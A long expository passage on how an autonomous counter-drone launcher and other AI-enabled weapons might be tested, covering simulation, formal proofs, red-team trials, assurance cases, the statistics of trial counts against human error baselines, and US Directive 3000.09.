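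Even a perfect inspection of the data cannot show what the software learned from it. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that should stop at stop signs but might brake at anything of a certain shade of red. Similarly, if most of the launcher's training pictures were taken in daytime, its software might learn to identify attack drones as dark shapes against a bright sky. The inspector would find every label correct, but the launcher would fail to recognize drones at night, when the army wants to run it without a supervisor.

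### Testing the software by itself

Testers next play recordings to the software and count its errors. They can run thousands of encounters in an afternoon and repeat them exactly. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing calls for a test set that shares no examples with the developers' data and the developers never see, so they cannot tune the software to it.

The independent set also has to include objects unlike those in the training data, such as kites or weather balloons. These matter most for unsupervised use, because the launcher has no human to consult and must hold fire on its own. Testers might play 500 recordings of such objects and count how many the software confidently labels as attack drones. This test can only cover unfamiliar objects that somebody thought to include.

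Such tests reveal less about learned software than about older software that follows written rules. Suppose a programmer writes a rule that the launcher must ignore anything slower than 10 metres per second. A tester who reads the code and tries 9, 10 and 11 can be confident about 5, because the program treats all speeds below 10 alike. Testers cannot make the same inference about a trained network, which may recognise a helicopter at 400 metres and at 600 yet fail at 500 because a power line crosses the picture.

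Testers of traditional weapons can rely on physics. A team that measures a wing at several speeds can use aerodynamics to estimate how it behaves at the speeds in between. The Department of Defense warns that components trained on data may have no physical model that predicts their outputs, so testers have to try many more conditions directly.

Each factor that affects performance multiplies the number of conditions to test. If the launcher's performance depends on ten factors, such as light, rain and the drone's speed, and each has ten settings, there are 10 billion combinations. If each encounter lasts a minute, a thousand computers running ten times faster than real time would need almost two years to simulate them all. The Department of Defense expects billions to trillions of combinations for autonomous systems. Comprehensive testing is therefore out of reach for many AI components,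 as the department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges.

Combinatorial testing makes the task manageable. Testers choose runs so that every pair of settings, such as heavy rain and a fast drone, occurs together at least once. With ten factors that each have ten settings, about 120 runs are enough to cover every pair, and about 1,300 to cover every set of three. The method can miss a fault that appears only when four settings combine, such as a small drone at dusk in rain in front of a wood. It can also miss a fault that appears only one time in ten, because testers may try each combination only once.

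CNAS points out that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with operational performance. A new version of the software might recognise 98 per cent of drones instead of 95 but take a second longer. In that second, a drone flying at 50 metres per second would come 50 metres closer, and more drones might get through.

### What mathematics can prove

Any test covers only some situations. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a design has a precisely stated property in every situation the model covers. In model checking, a computer examines every state that a simplified model of the system can reach. In theorem proving, engineers write a logical proof using software that checks each step.

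The launcher's boundary is a good candidate for proof. Suppose no interceptor may fly more than 3,000 metres from the depot. A small program, separate from the recognition software, monitors the interceptor's position and destroys it when its measured distance from the depot passes 2,950 metres. The engineers assume that the measurement is accurate to within 10 metres, that the interceptor flies no faster than 80 metres per second, and that it explodes within half a second of the measurement passing the limit. Under these assumptions, the interceptor can travel at most another 40 metres, and the measurement error adds at most 10, so it stays within 3,000 metres whatever the recognition software does.

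The proof holds only if its assumptions are correct. If jamming shifts the position reading by 200 metres, the interceptor could reach 3,190 metres. Fragments will also fall beyond the point of the explosion, so the army needs a wider margin if there are houses nearby. In trials, testers have to check the accuracy of the position reading under jamming, the top speed with a tailwind, and the time the interceptor takes to explode.

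Nobody can prove in the same way that the launcher never attacks a civilian. A boundary can be written as a set of coordinates, but there is no formula for identifying civilians from camera and radar readings. From a kilometre away, a shop-bought drone carrying a grenade may look identical to the same model carrying a box of medicine.

Engineers can prove narrower properties. They can sometimes prove that slight changes in brightness will not alter how a network classifies a particular photograph of a helicopter, but the proof covers only that photograph and its near-copies. They can also prove that the launcher never fires at an object after receiving a valid civil identification signal from it. That would protect airliners, but not a glider that transmits no such signal.

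Proofs about large programs can take too much computing power, so it helps to keep the part that needs proof small. Runtime assurance does this by using a simple monitor with fixed rules, which checks the learned software and overrides it when it is about to break a rule. The boundary program is such a monitor. It can take over part of the supervisor's work, but only for dangers that someone can state as a rule. A supervisor who sees a parachutist below the target can stop the attack even if nobody wrote a rule about parachutists.

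### Simulation and the reality gap

In a simulator, testers can send forty drones at the launcher at once, or an airliner across the path of an attack, without endangering anyone. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, says a simulator called the Joint Simulation Environment made adequate testing of the F-35 fighter possible. The simulator reproduced dense enemy threats that testers could not have arranged in the open air.

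The Department of Defense recommends running the weapon's actual software in the simulator where practical. Some decision programs run properly only at normal speed, however, so testers cannot use them to simulate months of encounters overnight. The department also prefers government-owned simulators, so that the developer's interests do not shape the results.

Simulators also differ from the field in ways their builders overlooked, which engineers call the reality gap. For example, simulated birds might glide smoothly while real ones flap and produce a flickering radar echo, so software that passes every simulated test could still fire at real birds. The Department of Defense therefore uses simulation to complement live testing and wants testers to compare the two.

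A simulator can match the average error rate in live tests without predicting the actual errors. Suppose the software makes five errors in 100 live encounters and five in a simulation of the same 100. If the live errors happened at dusk and the simulated ones in rain, the simulator predicted none of the real failures. Testers should therefore compare the results encounter by encounter and rely on the simulator only in conditions where they have done so. This is a serious limit for unsupervised use, because the rare and dangerous events that most need simulating have the fewest live results for comparison.

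### Bench tests with the real hardware

In hardware-in-the-loop tests, the launcher's own computer, motors and firing circuits run on a bench while a simulator feeds them artificial radar and camera signals. Engineers may have to compress a neural network to fit a small computer, and the Department of Defense tells testers in its manual to consider how compression affects the network. Testers can also measure delays. If a signal takes 0.3 seconds to pass through the system, a drone flying at 50 metres per second moves 15 metres in that time, and the interceptor may explode behind it.

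Bench tests find overheating, timing errors and parts that work alone but fail together. If a test uses an artificial signal that bypasses the lens, it cannot show the effect of mud on the lens.

A launcher that will work without a supervisor needs more tests of how it handles equipment failures. Engineers can cut cables, freeze the camera picture or crash the computer, and check each time that the launcher stops firing. A supervisor would probably notice a frozen picture eventually. An unsupervised launcher has to detect it itself, so the engineers should also freeze one camera while the others keep working.

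### Live trials

Live trials can be dangerous, so engineers analyse beforehand how the tests could go wrong. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They then ask how each command could cause harm if it is not given, if it is given, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts too long or too short. Finally, they work out what could lead to each harmful case.

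A 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, summarised by the Department of Defense, applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. Before the flight tests, a team of experts used the method to find 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. The protection against flying outside safe limits was inadequate, some procedures for handing control between the human and the network were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the return to human control safe was potentially unsafe.

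The case suggests that ordinary checks can miss many problems in how people and learned software work together. It does not show how many problems the experts missed, and another team might have found different ones because the method depends heavily on expertise. The method also does not produce a probability of an accident by itself.

Soldiers then operate the launcher against real drones in real weather. Only a live trial combines wind, mud, real radar echoes and tired operators. Everstine reports in *U.S. Army Counter UAS Demo Aims To Replicate Current Threats* that the US Army held such a trial of counter-drone technology in April 2025, the sixth in a series, with targets based on real-world threats.

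Live trials can also expose faults late in development. In fiscal year 2025, testers at the China Lake range in California tested the AARGM-ER, a US missile that homes in on radars, three times against simulated air defences. Only one test succeeded, as FlightGlobal reported from DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Three tests are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but the problems were serious enough to delay further tests. Units could have the missile before its main operational tests, which DOT&E does not expect until after initial operational capability, planned for early in fiscal year 2027.

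DOT&E says that safety, security, cost and logistics all limit live testing, and that the Pentagon has gaps in its ability to test with or against unmanned systems. Testers won't fly a full airliner past an armed launcher, but they can disarm the launcher, fly helicopters past it and record what it would have attacked. This tests the launcher's choice of targets, but not whether a real interceptor would turn away in time.

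If the range safety officer halts a trial because the launcher is aiming at the wrong aircraft, testers should record a wrong attack, as they would after a supervisor's veto. The results should also change the army's plans. The Department of Defense wants tests of AI-enabled systems to inform both the developers and the people who decide how to use the systems. If the launcher performs badly at dusk, the army could keep a supervisor on duty until it is fully dark.

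### Tests against an opposing team

In an ordinary trial, the targets follow the test plan. An opposing team, often called a red team, chooses its own ways to try to defeat the launcher, such as decoys, jamming or cyberattacks. The Pentagon is working to make test opponents more realistic. DOT&E reports improvements to 77 new and emerging threats and targets in fiscal year 2025. A new manual on cyber tests during development applies to all the department's systems (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*).

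Small, deliberate changes to an input can make a neural network give a wrong answer, even if a person would hardly notice them. An enemy might also tamper with the training data or probe the software to discover how it responds. The Department of Defense's manual requires realistic tests of whether a system can survive such attacks.

The army learns that a weakness exists if the opposing team succeeds, but learns much less if the team fails, because a real enemy may have more time or a better idea. Failure rates from ordinary trials can also be badly misleading. Suppose the launcher misses drones on one approach path in a thousand. It will miss about one drone in a thousand if they arrive by random paths, but an enemy who discovers the weak path will send every drone along it.

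A supervisor gives some protection against such tricks, since a person may wonder why twenty drones are all taking the same odd route. In tests for unsupervised use, the opposing team should have more time and more information about the launcher. It should also try to make the launcher attack friendly aircraft, because nobody will be there to question its choice of target.

### Monitoring and retesting after fielding

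The Department of Defense accepts that testers often cannot finish testing complex autonomous systems before deployment, partly because many of the worst failures are very rare. Its manual on operational testing calls for measures such as automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Testers also have to make it possible to detect data drift promptly. Data drift happens when inputs in the field begin to differ from those used in training.

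Suppose the launcher's software identifies 3 per cent of objects with low confidence in spring and 9 per cent in July. Investigators discover that farmers have started using drones to spray their crops. The launcher has not attacked one of these drones yet, but the army now knows that the launcher needs new tests.

This warning appears only if the software is unsure. If it confidently classifies the crop sprayers as attack drones, the figure stays at 3 per cent. To discover the mistake, someone has to find out what the launcher shot down. A supervisor may have seen the target, but an unsupervised launcher may leave only fragments in a field. The army should record every engagement and have people examine the recordings and wreckage before the launcher can repeat the mistake many times.

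Engineers will also change the launcher. Under US policy, set out in the Department of Defense's guidebook, new or revised operating states, such as searching, tracking, firing and reloading, need their own tests. Changes to how the weapon moves between states may call for new operational tests of the whole system. Switching the launcher to unsupervised use removes the person who could interrupt the step from tracking to firing, so the army should treat the switch as a change in how the weapon moves between states.

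Developers can reduce retesting by isolating critical code. If the boundary program runs separately from the screen display, a new menu needs only a short test. The recognition network still needs the full set of trials after each retraining.

### Tying the evidence together

By this stage the army has thousands of pages of results, but no single test settles whether the launcher is safe enough. An assurance case is an argument built from these results. Its writers state a claim, divide it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one, and explain why the evidence is sufficient. They also list possible defeaters, facts that would undermine the argument, and try to answer them.

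Suppose the army claims that the launcher will wrongly attack at most one in 1,000 crewed aircraft that come within range. Part of the case might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The software wrongly selects at most 20 in 1,000 crewed aircraft | Independent recordings and flights past a disarmed launcher | The tests included too few gliders |
| The identification check blocks attacks on 95 per cent of crewed aircraft | A proof about the code and a survey of local air traffic | The software may tend to select aircraft that transmit no signal |
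| No interceptor flies beyond 3,000 metres | A proof about the boundary program and trials under jamming | The position error exceeds 10 metres |

The authors multiply the 20 wrong selections by the 5 per cent that the identification check fails to block, and get one wrong attack in 1,000. But a reviewer finds that 15 of the 20 aircraft are gliders and microlights that transmit no signal. The check can block only the other five, so the launcher would attack 15 aircraft. Each test result is correct, but the authors wrongly assumed that the two safeguards fail independently.

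If a launcher would make 15 wrong attacks without a supervisor where the army claimed one, and trials show that a supervisor would stop 14 of them, the army's claim holds only for supervised use. A case written for supervised use therefore cannot support unsupervised use until other evidence replaces the part about the supervisor.

The Department of Defense notes that assurance cases take a lot of work and that it can be hard to calculate how much confidence they justify. The people who write them may also be the ones seeking approval, so independent reviewers should look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could be wrong. In this example, the reviewers could suggest limiting unsupervised use to night, when gliders and microlights rarely fly. The army would then need a survey of night traffic and new tests of the software with the night camera, because the figure of 20 in 1,000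 came from daylight flights.

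## How many trials would show that a weapon errs less than people

The army in the launcher example claimed that its weapon would wrongly attack at most one in 1,000 crewed aircraft. To support such a claim, testers have to expose the weapon to many protected objects and count its errors. Each encounter with a protected object, such as a helicopter or an ambulance, is one trial, and each wrongful attack is one error.

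### Tests without a single error

A launcher that wrongly attacks one aircraft in 1,000 has a 99.9 per cent chance of completing any one trial without an error. Its chance of completing 3,000 independent trials without an error is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent, and a worse launcher would have a smaller chance. Testers who see no errors in 3,000 trials can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below one in 1,000.

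More generally, if the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* for tests of more than about 30 trials. So 300 error-free trials support a limit of one error in 100, and 30,000 support one in 10,000. A weapon whose true error rate is above the limit would pass such a test at most one time in 20. The chance that a weapon that has passed meets the limit is not necessarily 95 per cent, because it also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

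Short demonstrations prove very little by this rule. A weapon that makes no mistakes in 20 trials could still err about one time in seven. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, is slightly more cautious and reports that a robot that succeeds 20 times out of 20 could have a true success rate as low as 83.2 per cent, or about one failure in six.

If the weapon makes one error during testing, testers need considerably more trials. The table shows the total number of trials they need to support an error rate of at most one in 1,000.

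| Errors seen | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan 3,000 trials but run another 1,700 whenever they see one error, a launcher that errs on average once in 1,000 trials gets a second chance and passes 7.7 per cent of the time instead of 5. Sequential tests avoid this problem by fixing in advance the points at which testers may stop. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test for comparing robots' control software that cuts the number of trials by up to 32 per cent without raising the risk of a wrong conclusion.

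The shortest test also fails many good weapons. A launcher that errs on average once in 3,000 trials has a third of the permitted error rate, yet it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. It would have an 86 per cent chance of passing a test of 10,500 trials that allows five errors. A manufacturer with a good product should therefore prefer the longer test, if the army can pay for it.

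### Comparing the weapon with people

To show that its weapon errs less than soldiers do, an army has to measure both error rates, and both measurements are uncertain. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 2 per cent of the protected objects they meet and the weapon wrongly attacks 1 per cent. In 100 trials of each, the soldiers would make two errors on average and the weapon one, but the weapon could easily make more errors than the soldiers by chance.

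Testers usually set two requirements. A weapon that is no better than soldiers should pass at most 5 per cent of the time, and a weapon that really does err half as often should pass at least 80 per cent of the time. Statisticians call the second figure the power of the test. If *h* is the human error rate and *w* the weapon's, the number of trials of each is approximately

*n* = 6.18 × [*h*(1 − *h*) + *w*(1 − *w*)] / (*h* − *w*)²

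The factor 6.18 is the square of the sum of 1.645 and 0.842, the normal-distribution values for the 5 and 80 per cent. If *h* is 0.02 and *w* is 0.01, the formula gives about 1,800 trials each for the soldiers and the weapon.

| Soldiers' error rate | Weapon's error rate | Trials of each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 155 |
| 2% | 1% | 1,800 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 8,500 |
| 2% | 1.8% | 58,000 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 18,500 |
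| 0.02% | 0.01% | 185,000 |

If the weapon errs half as often as soldiers, the number of trials each needs is roughly 37 divided by the soldiers' error rate. In that many trials, the soldiers would make about 37 errors and the weapon about 18. Lower error rates require more trials, so the weapons and soldiers an army would most like to have are the hardest to compare.

Testers can reduce the number of trials by showing the same scenes to soldiers and the weapon. If half of the weapon's errors fall on scenes that the soldiers also get wrong, about 1,200 scenes are enough instead of 1,800. An official might also accept an easier test, which shows only that the weapon is not much worse than soldiers, not that it errs less. If the true error rates are 1 per cent for the weapon and 2 per cent for soldiers, testers need about 800 trials of each to show that the weapon's rate is no more than half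 a percentage point above the soldiers' rate.

The best-known calculation of this kind is for self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, took the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles as the human benchmark. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars were in fact 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a test with an 80 per cent chance of showing that they were safer would take about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years with the same 100 cars.

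Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as exactly known, which they admit is optimistic. Their figure comes from a single year, and the rate had fallen from 1.73 in 1994. The human rates for injuries and crashes are even less certain, because people do not report all of them. Treating the soldiers' error rate as exactly known would likewise cut the weapon trials in the 2 per cent example from 1,800 to about 1,000 and remove the need for soldiers' trials. The army could safely do this only if it already knew that rate very precisely.

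### Why real trials count for less than the formulas suggest

The formulas hold only if the trials are independent, and trials on a range rarely are. Suppose testers run 3,000 clean trials, 100 a day for 30 days. If the weapon fails only in a certain kind of haze, and the haze lasts all day, the testers have sampled the weather only 30 times. Thirty clean days are compatible with haze on almost one day in ten. *Physical AI* lists shared set-ups, shared operators and continuous operation among the reasons robot trials may be correlated, and notes that testing at more sites can be more useful than repeating the training when results vary mainly between sites. For the same reason, 100 trials at each of 30 ranges are better evidence than 3,000 at one.

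Tests of soldiers have the same weakness. If 18 soldiers each face 100 scenes, the results may mostly reflect how good those 18 happen to be at the task. An army that wants to know how its gunners perform needs to test many of them, even if each does only a few trials.

Setting a separate error limit for each class of object multiplies the number of trials needed. An army that wants a limit of one error in 1,000 for five classes of protected vehicle, each by day, at night and in smoke, needs 15 sets of 3,000 trials without an error, or 45,000 trials in all.

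Differences between the tests and the war can matter even more. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, warns that machine-learning software finds patterns reliably only in surroundings similar to those it was trained in. Suppose 1 per cent of the protected objects in a war are of a kind the testers never tried, such as vehicles that refugees have covered in scrap metal. In the worst case, the weapon attacks all of them, and its overall error rate could be as high as 1.1 per cent even after 3,000 trials without an error. More trials with familiar kinds of object would hardly lower that limit.

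Testers can give the hardest scenes extra weight, but they cannot save trials by using only those. They also need a large random sample of ordinary scenes, because a weapon that handles the hardest ones may still fail in the rest. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that all four AI autopilots it studied failed in scenes that were not among the most critical, at rates of 1.7 to 7.3 per cent in one or two types of scene. Autopilots that consist of a single trained model had many more such failures than those built from separate modules. Weapon software of the same kind may recognise an ambulance half hidden by smoke and then attack one in plain view.

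Every retraining resets the count, so an army that retrains its weapon every two weeks would need 78,000 clean trials a year to keep an upper limit of one in 1,000 on its error rate. The count restarts even when the retraining is meant to fix an error that the trials exposed, because the new version is untested and the fix may have caused another fault.

### Attempts to get round the numbers

Engineers faced this problem long before they had trained models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers flight-control software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running a single copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

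Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which predict how reliable a program will become from how its failure rate falls as bugs are fixed. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. If the program ran in a slow system that handles one input a minute, and tests ran 1,000 times faster than real time, finding that bug would still take 42 years.

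Weapons can still be tested usefully despite these results, because aircraft software has to meet a far stricter limit. Staging three thousand encounters with helicopters or ambulances is expensive but possible. Testing becomes difficult again when an army fields large numbers of weapons. If they meet a million protected objects during a war, an error rate of one in 1,000 means 1,000 wrongful attacks. To keep the expected number to ten, the army would need a limit of one in 100,000, which takes 300,000 trials without an error. The army can run that many trials in simulation, but Butler and Finelli point out that someone also has to determine whether each answer was correct.

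Later work on self-driving cars has mostly tried to combine test results with other evidence. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) finds that researchers most often use significance tests, growth models and conservative Bayesian inference. It warns against trusting the growth models in advance. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from what an assessor already believes about the system, for instance from its design, and fills every gap in that belief with the most pessimistic assumption.

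A strong prior belief can reduce the number of trials needed. For example, an assessor might be 90 per cent sure, before any trials, that a weapon errs at most once in 10,000 encounters, and have no opinion about the remaining 10 per cent. On the most pessimistic assumptions, about 830 clean trials would make the assessor 95 per cent sure that the weapon errs less than once in 1,000. An assessor who starts only 50 per cent sure would need about 3,300, more than the ordinary rule requires. Because the reduction depends on the prior belief, the army has to justify that belief with evidence about the weapon, not just an engineer's optimism.

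A single error can also undo the reduction in trials that prior belief allows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calculates how many further clean classifications different conservative assessors need after one failure. One type of assessor never regains confidence, however many clean classifications follow. The same would happen to the weapon's assessor, because the most pessimistic reading of "at most once in 10,000" is that the weapon never errs, and one error disproves that. An army that plans to rely on prior belief should therefore state precisely, before the trials, what the belief is and what it will do if an error occurs.

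### How often people attack the wrong target

To compare a weapon with people, testers need to know how many protected objects soldiers encountered and how many of those they wrongly attacked. Armies have some information about the wrongful attacks but almost none about the total encounters, because nobody files a report after correctly deciding not to attack.

Larry Lewis, an analyst at the US research organisation CNA, has studied civilian casualties in greater detail than most. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on several thousand incidents. Analysts first used its method to study friendly fire, meaning attacks on one's own side. They reconstructed each incident from investigation reports, combat-system data and press accounts, then looked for recurring causes. In Afghanistan they did this during the war so that commanders could act on the results.

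Lewis's report for CNA (2018) attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, in which soldiers attacked civilians they believed were military targets. In one case, soldiers on a mountain mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that human error caused the vast majority and deliberate decisions to accept the harm caused the rest. These findings support Arkin's claim that soldiers make many mistakes that a better recogniser might avoid, but a share of casualties doesn't show how often soldiers err.

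Lewis and Ilachinski use a rate, the number of strikes that harmed civilians divided by all strikes, but it cannot serve as the baseline for a recognition test because it leaves out the civilians whom soldiers considered and spared. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 strikes and misidentify civilians in five of them. If they considered 500 groups of civilians in all, their error rate was 1 per cent. If they considered 50,000, it was 0.01 per cent. The strike records would be the same in both cases, but to show that a weapon errs half as often, an army would need about 3,700 trials each of the weapon and the soldiers in the first case and 370,000 each in the second.

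The rate also changes with the setting, the enemy's tactics and the type of operation. In January 2011, analysts noticed that it was rising for several types of operation in Afghanistan, and it fell again after headquarters changed its procedures. An army that tested a weapon against figures from that January would have set an easier standard than one that used figures from a few months later.

According to Lewis, drone strikes in Afghanistan caused civilian-casualty incidents at ten times the rate of strikes by manned aircraft, despite the drones' good cameras and precise missiles. Lewis blames the complex chain of command and poor exchange of information in drone operations. In Uruzgan province in 2010, analysts watching a drone's video reported children near a group of vehicles, but the soldiers on the ground never received the report and called in helicopters. The attack caused 23 civilian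 casualties. The analysts would have answered correctly in a test with photographs, so a human baseline has to measure the whole team.

The records of mistakes are incomplete too. Lewis and Ilachinski accept that the military's tracking was far from perfect, and *Mistakes in War* (2024) lists over-reliance on inadequate video among the weaknesses of US investigations. It also separates misidentification from other mistakes, such as failing to notice civilians near a target or firing just before a civilian walks into the area. Better target recognition would prevent only misidentification, so an army that counted every civilian casualty as a human recognition error would make its weapon look better than it is.

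Friendly-fire statistics have similar limits. CNA reports that friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 US casualties in the main fighting in Iraq in 2003, or 17 per cent. If a stronger enemy had caused ten times as many casualties, the same 19 would have been about 2 per cent of the total. The figures also include machine errors. Before the Patriot shot down the US Navy F/A-18, its computer had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, and the battery fired automatically seconds after the operator changed its mode. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Patriot's malfunction to poor contact between the Army's users and the software's developers. Counting that death as human error would make a new autonomous weapon compare better with people because of a fault in an earlier machine.

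The 2006 ethics survey, on which Arkin relied, cannot supply the baseline either, because it counted mistreatment such as theft and kicking rather than wrongful attacks, as Wood (2007) reported in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. About 1,300 soldiers and 450 marines answered anonymously. According to HuffPost, their units were chosen for heavy exposure to combat, so the 10 per cent who admitted mistreatment may overstate the rate across the whole force. But fewer than half of the marines, and slightly more than half of the soldiers, said they would report a comrade for killing or wounding an innocent civilian, so official records of deliberate harm may be too low.

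Controlled comparisons avoid the problem of missing encounters, because the testers know how many scenes they showed. One such comparison involves Maven, a US system that finds military objects in satellite images and other data. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, says that human analysts identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, with worse results outside deserts. About 40 trials of each would reliably detect a gap that large, so it is unlikely to be chance unless the test was very small. However, the figures do not include how often either mistook a protected object for a target, and they describe an early version of a technology that has improved quickly.

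*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people identified aircraft using a guide and advice that was sometimes wrong. The 516 West Point cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for 1,592 members of the public. The experiment did not compare people with a machine working alone, but it shows that the choice of people can more than double the human error rate and so halve the number of trials a weapon needs to look better than them.

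### Cheaper ways to gather the evidence

Narrower conditions of use reduce the number of trials needed most directly, because fewer protected objects come within the weapon's reach. Suppose an army will accept at most one wrongful attack in 100 missions. Over a busy town, where the weapon encounters 1,000 protected objects per mission, its error rate can be no higher than one in 100,000, and showing this takes 300,000 trials without an error. Over open sea, where it encounters ten, the limit is one in 1,000, and 3,000 such trials are enough. Testers also have fewer kinds of weather, terrain and object to cover. However, the sea trials give the army almost no evidence about how the weapon would perform over the town.

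Simulation can supply the large number of trials needed, but a million simulated encounters without an error put a tight upper limit only on the weapon's error rate in the simulator. Testers can use simulation to search for the weapon's weak points, then run live trials on those and on a random sample of ordinary scenes.

Silent running is more promising. The weapon's software processes the same scenes that human operators see and records what it would attack, but it cannot fire. If 20 air-defence posts each see 50 civil aircraft a day, the software is tested on 1,000 real encounters daily. The army can measure wrongful attacks this way in peacetime because civilians are always present, though it needs enemies to measure missed targets. Silent running also fills the gap in the human baseline by recording the objects that people decided to spare.

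The measured error rate depends on who decides which selections were wrong. Suppose that in 10,000 encounters with protected objects the operators wrongly select 200 and the software wrongly selects 100, with no overlap. If testers treat the operators' decisions as correct, the software appears to make 300 errors, although it made half as many as the operators. Someone other than the operators has to establish what each object was. Testers should investigate every disagreement, plus a sample of the cases in which the operators and the software agreed, since both may have been wrong.

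Silent running also cannot show what would have happened next. Kalra and Paddock describe the same problem with test drivers who take the wheel to prevent a crash, after which developers have to work out what the car would have done. Software running silently on a drone may request a closer look that the operator never takes, or select a target that it would have dropped a second later. And an enemy has no reason to develop tricks against a weapon that never fires.

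Staged release partly addresses this problem by letting the weapon fire, at first only where mistakes are least likely. Lewis calls for a "crawl-walk-run" approach that starts in settings such as air defence and underwater operations. The US Army already trains this way with Maven, in targeting exercises that begin with basic simulations and end with live rounds against practice targets, according to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies for self-driving cars, with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

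An army could make each stage of real use about a third longer than the last, as long as the weapon makes no errors. After 3,000 clean trials, the army could let the weapon meet 1,000 protected objects in real operations and expect at most about one wrongful attack. If there is none, the weapon has 4,000 clean encounters, and the same level of risk allows about 1,300 more. After eight clean stages, it has about 30,000 clean encounters, and the upper limit on its error rate is about one in 10,000. If the weapon errs, the army should return it to an earlier stage. This works only if the conditions stay the same and someone checks what the weapon attacked, which is easiest while a supervisor is still watching.

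Each stage must also be lawful on the evidence available when it starts, because the duties to civilians apply in a pilot study as in any other attack. People near the weapon could be harmed by its remaining errors and, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, have not agreed to take part. An army should therefore learn as much as it can from silent running before the first live stage, and hold that stage where few civilians pass.

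## What the United States requires before approval

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 governs the decision to begin each stage of releasing a weapon that selects its own targets. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved its 2023 replacement, which has the same title.

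The directive is an internal policy, not a law. It binds the whole department, including the armed services, but no other agency, so the CIA could use the same drone without following it. The department's leaders can also rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Some recent documents call the department the Department of War, a secondary name it has used since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

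### Whether the 2023 version still applies

The White House's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026. By early December the department did not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text still applies. The White House also ordered a yearly review, which CSIS points out puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. A weapon that takes four years to develop could face different rules at its second approval than at its first.

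The White House memorandum gives some idea of what the new version may contain. It calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A weapon that nobody is watching hardly fits that definition during an attack. It might fit if the correction can come afterwards, such as in the next software update, but that would not help anyone the weapon had already attacked. The new directive would need to specify whether correction must be possible during an attack or can come later.

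### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define the phrase. In a 2018 paper for the international talks, the US government said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. It added that people can exercise judgment without manual control, by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. On that reading, a commander who sends a drone into an uninhabited valley for an hour has exercised judgment even if nobody watches the drone.

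No trial can measure whether a level of judgment is appropriate, but some of the directive's more specific rules are testable. The 2023 version requires the weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, whereas the 2012 version mentioned only time. The controls must also be easy for trained operators to understand, show the state of the system, and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Testers can measure how far a drone strays beyond its search area and how many operators can say which mode it is in, but the directive does not specify what results are acceptable.

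### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

In 2012 the Department of Defense wrote that testing, training and doctrine "will ensure" that weapons work as anticipated. Since 2023 it has required only that these measures provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will do so. The change may matter less than it seems, because the 2023 section on testing still says the purpose of testing is "to ensure" that weapons work as anticipated.

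The newer phrase more accurately describes what tests can do, since no number of trials can rule out an error. But it does not specify how confident officials must be, or of what. Suppose a weapon makes no errors in 300 independent trials with protected objects. Testers can be 95 per cent confident that it errs less than once in 100 encounters, 78 per cent confident that it errs less than once in 200, and only 26 per cent confident that it errs less than once in 1,000. Officials could choose whichever of these figures supported the decision they already favoured.

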